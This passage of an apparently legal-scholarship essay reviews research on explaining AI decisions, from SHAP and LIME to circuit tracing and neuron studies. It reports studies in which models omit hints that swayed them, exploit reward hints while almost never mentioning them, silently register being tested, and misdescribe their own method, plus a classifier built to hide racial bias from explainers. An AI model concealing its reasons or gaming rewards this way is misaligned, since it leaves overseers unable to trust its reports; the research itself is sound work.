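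The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously around its value in the case at hand, and that some of the comparison data lie outside the range of changes under study. The type of model must be flexible enough to follow any given pattern near the case while behaving differently elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are that flexible, but linear models are not.

Two hypothetical credit models that use only income illustrate the theorem. Both score an applicant who earns $40,000 at 60, and both average 50 across the comparison data, so income receives an attribution of +10 in each. But around $40,000, one model's score rises with income and the other's falls. Their scores at other incomes keep the two averages equal. Someone who sees only the +10 can't tell which model she has, or whether earning slightly more would raise the applicant's score.

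Suppose a rule for reading attributions has at least a 90% chance of recognising any model whose score rises. Then there is a model with a falling score that the rule has at most a 10% chance of recognising. Someone who ignored the attribution and answered "rising" nine times out of ten would do equally well, which is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean by doing no better than random guessing.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and the models that developers train might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets. Five were tables, including one of credit approvals, and three were sets of small images. The researchers trained ten neural networks on each dataset and used attributions to guess whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the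 tests. LIME and other methods that focus on the area around a case sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

To find the correct answers, the researchers made 20 copies of each case, varied one input across them and ran the network on each copy. Direct queries thus gave the answers that SHAP had failed to provide. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that repeated queries can reliably detect whether a model is sensitive to an input, provided its output cannot change too abruptly. One example tested whether small changes to ten pixels, such as those of a watermark, could noticeably alter a model's output. About 20,000 queries would detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time and never report it falsely. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, so this approach suits narrow questions, for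 which it predicts a model's behaviour better than a ranking does.

### Rankings that change or mislead

Attribution methods often disagree about which inputs mattered most to a model's output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had often met such conflicts. One recalled a refused loan where one method showed that a bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal and another showed that it had counted against it. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. The conflicts were worst for news articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same positions. For photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked image regions in nearly the same order, but two other methods that ranked individual pixels hardly agreed at all.

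*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats some of these conflicts as less alarming. It argues that many methods calculate different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. An expert should first check that two methods explain the same output and compare the case with the same data. In court, though, each side could still choose the quantity that helped it, unless the judge decided which one answered the legal question.

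A single method can produce different explanations of the same decision. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP repeatedly on the same trained model and the same case. For one confident credit refusal, the first run ranked loan size, existing credit lines and loan length highest, while another ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. SHAP fills in missing inputs from a sample of other cases, and each run drew a new sample of 100. The order of the inputs remained unstable even with an improved sampling method.

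This instability comes from the estimate, since the model has not changed. An expert can reduce it by using more data. In one of their larger experiments, Hwang and colleagues took about 24 hours to explain 9,000 cases once each, or roughly ten seconds per case, so an expert studying one disputed loan could use a far bigger sample. She should at least run the method several times before telling a court which factor ranked first.

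Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of their importance can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. More computing does not solve this problem. In their example, a lender trains a credit model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. Income may rank first in about half the models and the debt-to-income ratio in the other half. Averaging over many models gives a stable result, but only by treating some inputs as tied. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares SHAP attributions across models that make the same predictions and traces the differences to the type of model.

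An expert with a snapshot of the model that made the decision can still rank its inputs by importance. But a bank that has overwritten the model cannot recover that ranking by training another on the same data, because the new model may make the same decision with a different ranking.

A developer can also deliberately make a ranking misleading. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed that a developer can build a classifier that decides by race alone but whose explanations look innocuous. The deception changed the explanations but left the classifiers' decisions on realistic cases as biased as before. Comparing those decisions by race, as ProPublica did with COMPAS, could therefore still expose the bias. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the deception.

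## What a model's internals and its own explanations reveal

Anyone who has a model's coefficients can study how it computes its answers and which inputs change them. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour through the computations of its internal parts. Bathaee gives three reasons to doubt that they can succeed: no single neuron encodes a distinct part of a decision, what neurons encode is often unintelligible to people, and networks will probably become less transparent as they become more complex.

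### A small network with a known algorithm

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the whole algorithm that a small network used for its single task. The network added two numbers between 0 and 112 and gave the remainder after division by 113, so for 60 and 70 the answer was 17. The researchers trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. It first memorised these and began to get the other pairs right only much later in training.

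Picture a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks. To add 60 and 70, turn the hand 60 marks and then another 70, and it passes zero once and stops at 17. The network worked in much this way. It represented each number by the sine and cosine of an angle, and combined the angles using identities from school trigonometry, such as:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

The network scored every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), where a and b are the two numbers and w sets how far the hand turns for each unit. The score is largest when c is the correct remainder. On a single dial some wrong answers score almost as well, so the network added up the scores from five dials that turn at different speeds. Only the correct answer scores high on all five. When the researchers deleted the network's activity at any of these speeds, its errors rose sharply, while deleting activity at other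 speeds did little harm.

Most of the neurons affected only one of the five dials, so they had identifiable functions. But many neurons shared each dial, and no single neuron determined an answer. Bathaee's account is right that the decision in this network was spread over many neurons, but it was still intelligible. Addition is a favourable case, however, because it has a mathematical theory that helped the researchers recognise what they had found, and nobody has a comparable theory of creditworthiness.

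### Tracing one answer in a language model

Language models write text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They are far larger than the addition network, and many of their neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

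In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) got round this problem by studying a substitute for the model. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neurons using "features". Only a few features are active at once, and a feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token. The resulting attribution graph maps the steps from prompt to answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the less influential ones, and researchers group and label what remains by hand.

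Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, where they worked. Asked to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The graph contained both kinds of route. Alongside a shortcut, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

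The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers had to check it against Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but those for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model gave the capitals of other states. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. If the answer had come only from a memorised sentence, replacing the Texas features with the California ones should not have produced California's capital.

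An expert who can only change the inputs could not have done this experiment, because the prompt never mentions Texas. But Lindsey and colleagues write that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues' best substitute for a smaller model predicted the same next token as that model on only half of the test prompts. They can correct the mismatch for any one prompt, but the correction is uninterpretable.

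The graphs also leave out part of the process. A language model moves information from one word to another through a mechanism called attention. The method takes these movements as given, so it shows which information moved but not why. If a model uses one line of a long loan file but not another, the parties may be disputing exactly that selection.

### What individual neurons do

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers may not always need a substitute. It reports that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes its verbs agree with their subjects. It also reports that small sets of neurons handle the step from a city to its state, and that adjusting them could change the model's answer.

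In October, Cammarata made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire. He had helped establish the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts, and now thinks that he and others misread the evidence. A famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now attributes this to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

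His figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model whose weights are public. Each neuron's positive and negative activity is counted separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

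The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it may have several jobs if weak responses count but only one if they don't. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against relying on the exact number.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it active. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another openly available model, is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron adds "John". An automatic description of when the neuron is active did not mention the name. In the sampled cases, a neuron added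 two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

They also found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after someone changes many neurons, though these neurons generally represent concepts related to that fact. The knowledge is spread out, as Bathaee said, but people can still interpret many of the neurons. His claim that no single neuron encodes a distinct part of the decision is therefore too strong if it means that neurons have no distinct roles, but closer to the truth if it means that one neuron rarely determines the outcome.

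Critics doubt that researchers understand a model well just because they can interpret its neurons. The news report about Cammarata's essay cites Chris Potts of Stanford University, who called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, since researchers may know what most neurons respond to without understanding how the neurons work together.

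A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gives firmer measurements for some of the essay's claims. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model, and a second AI model used them to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is a fairly easy comparison because most random text has nothing to do with a given neuron's subject. The paper also reports that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

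### From a neuron's role to a reason

Suppose a credit model has a neuron that responds to recent bankruptcies, and the neuron was active when the model refused a particular applicant. This shows that the model registered her bankruptcy, but not that it refused her because of it. Other neurons may have cancelled the effect, or her low income may have been enough for a refusal anyway. An expert could use the neuron's description only as a starting point, and would have to suppress the neuron, run the model again, and check whether other neurons carried the same information.

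She would also need to guard against convincing but meaningless explanations. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond, because a standard analysis ran so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that research on neural networks has the same problem. Feature attribution, methods that look for concepts inside a network, and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of a network whose coefficients are still random, although it has no learned reasoning to explain.

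Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against a specific alternative and stating how uncertain it is. In a lawsuit, the opposing side could ask the expert to run her method on an untrained copy of the model. If the copy produces an equally persuasive explanation of the bankruptcy, the original explanation deserves little weight. The Dallas experiment is harder to dismiss this way, because replacing Texas with California produced a specific answer that the proposed explanation had predicted.

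### Reasoning in writing

Bathaee wrote that a black-box AI, unlike a person, cannot communicate its reasons. Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An investigator can read this text much as she would a memo, but she needs to know whether it gives the model's real reasons.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards a particular answer. Some hints were remarks that a professor favoured that answer, and others were hidden in the data accompanying the question. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of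 these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings that rewarded a wrong answer and included a hint revealing which answer that was. The models learned to exploit the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

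The researchers planted the hints in these experiments, and the questions were easy enough for a model to answer without writing out all its reasoning. On a long task that a model cannot do without writing, the text may have to contain more of the reasoning. But newer models need the text less. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites an OpenAI finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

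Researchers can sometimes detect what a model's output leaves out. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. An accurate reconstruction means the words carried information about the activity. When they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where its internal activity represented the situation as a test but this did not appear in its output. They confirmed these findings by other methods because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a technique that identifies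 the concepts a model is ready to put into words, and also found internal reasoning missing from a model's output.

A model asked how it reached an answer may describe a method it did not use. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. Their graph showed that the model had instead combined two routes, one that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out that it must end in 5. Its explanation was a good account of how people add, which it could have learned from their writing.

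Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of what a model took into account than of what it ignored. If a bank's model produces an explanation that cites an applicant's income as the reason for refusing her, her zip code may still have influenced the decision. If the explanation lists her zip code as a factor against her, an expert has good reason to change the zip code and run the model again. The second run would show whether the zip code was outcome-determinative, which the text alone would not.

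The text may also be evidence about people. Suppose Bathaee's trading program had written that it was retweeting an article to push up a share price before selling. If its designer had read this and let the program continue, the investors would have evidence of what he knew. If he had deliberately avoided reading it, they could argue that he was wilfully blind. They could make either argument even if the written reasoning were incomplete, though the text alone would not prove that he wanted the program to push up the price.

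### The forecast of growing opacity, eight years later

One way to test Bathaee's forecast is to count how many neurons a model needs for each prediction. Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2% of the activity in most of their model's neurons and found that its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 other models of various sizes would have to keep for the same small loss of accuracy. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of the same basic design, though in one of them by a factor of only 1.4.

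Following a whole decision therefore takes more reading in a larger model, as Bathaee predicted, but the individual parts have not become harder to understand in the same way. Cammarata retrained versions of an older image model, InceptionV1, across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that people can broadly interpret all of them. In the original version, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After design changes that engineers had introduced to help deep networks learn, 99% to 100% of them were. The model's size and training data stayed the same.

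Bathaee's argument against regulating transparency assumes that a legal minimum would limit performance. In this image model, changes meant to improve learning also made the neurons easier to interpret. Performance and transparency therefore need not conflict, though one model is not enough to establish that they usually go together.

The recent evidence on written reasoning points the other way, since more capable models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Researchers have also become less ambitious about explaining models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda, who had recovered the addition algorithm, and seven colleagues, announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate safety problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar change, which Lindsey attributes mainly to the urgent need to investigate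 and monitor current models, so it does not prove that a complete explanation is impossible. Still, Bathaee's forecast has held up reasonably well for whole decisions but poorly for their parts.

### Where a partly traced model belongs

Haiku's answer about Dallas fits neither of Bathaee's categories. The researchers learned a good deal about how the model reached that answer, which should be impossible with a strong black box. But they did not obtain a ranking of the model's variables, which defines a weak one.

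A ranking of the prompt's words would also have missed Texas, the most informative part of the explanation, because it was a step inside the model and not an input. The ranking might put "Dallas" and "capital" at the top whether the model had worked out the state or memorised the answer.

The same could happen in Bathaee's sentencing example. A ranking might show that zip code was the third most important factor, while a trace might show that the program used zip code to estimate a defendant's race and recommended a longer sentence based on that estimate. That finding would not prove that the judge intended to discriminate, but the court would learn much more about the basis of the recommendation. It would also rule out the innocent explanation that zip code had only stood in for something like access to a treatment programme.

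Tracing also works for only some decisions. If an expert can explain a quarter of a model's answers, it would be odd to call the model transparent for those and a strong black box for the rest. Yet those explanations don't help a defendant whose case involves one of the other answers. Bathaee's categories describe whole systems, but a lawsuit is usually about one decision. In a lawsuit, it would be more accurate to say which questions about the decision an expert can answer and how those answers can be checked.

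The answer will also depend on access. A rejected applicant who can only submit inputs may be able to find out what would have changed her result, but she cannot suppress a feature or swap one internal step for another. Her expert would need a snapshot of the model that includes its weights to do that. If no suitable substitute network exists, the expert would also need the time and money to train one.
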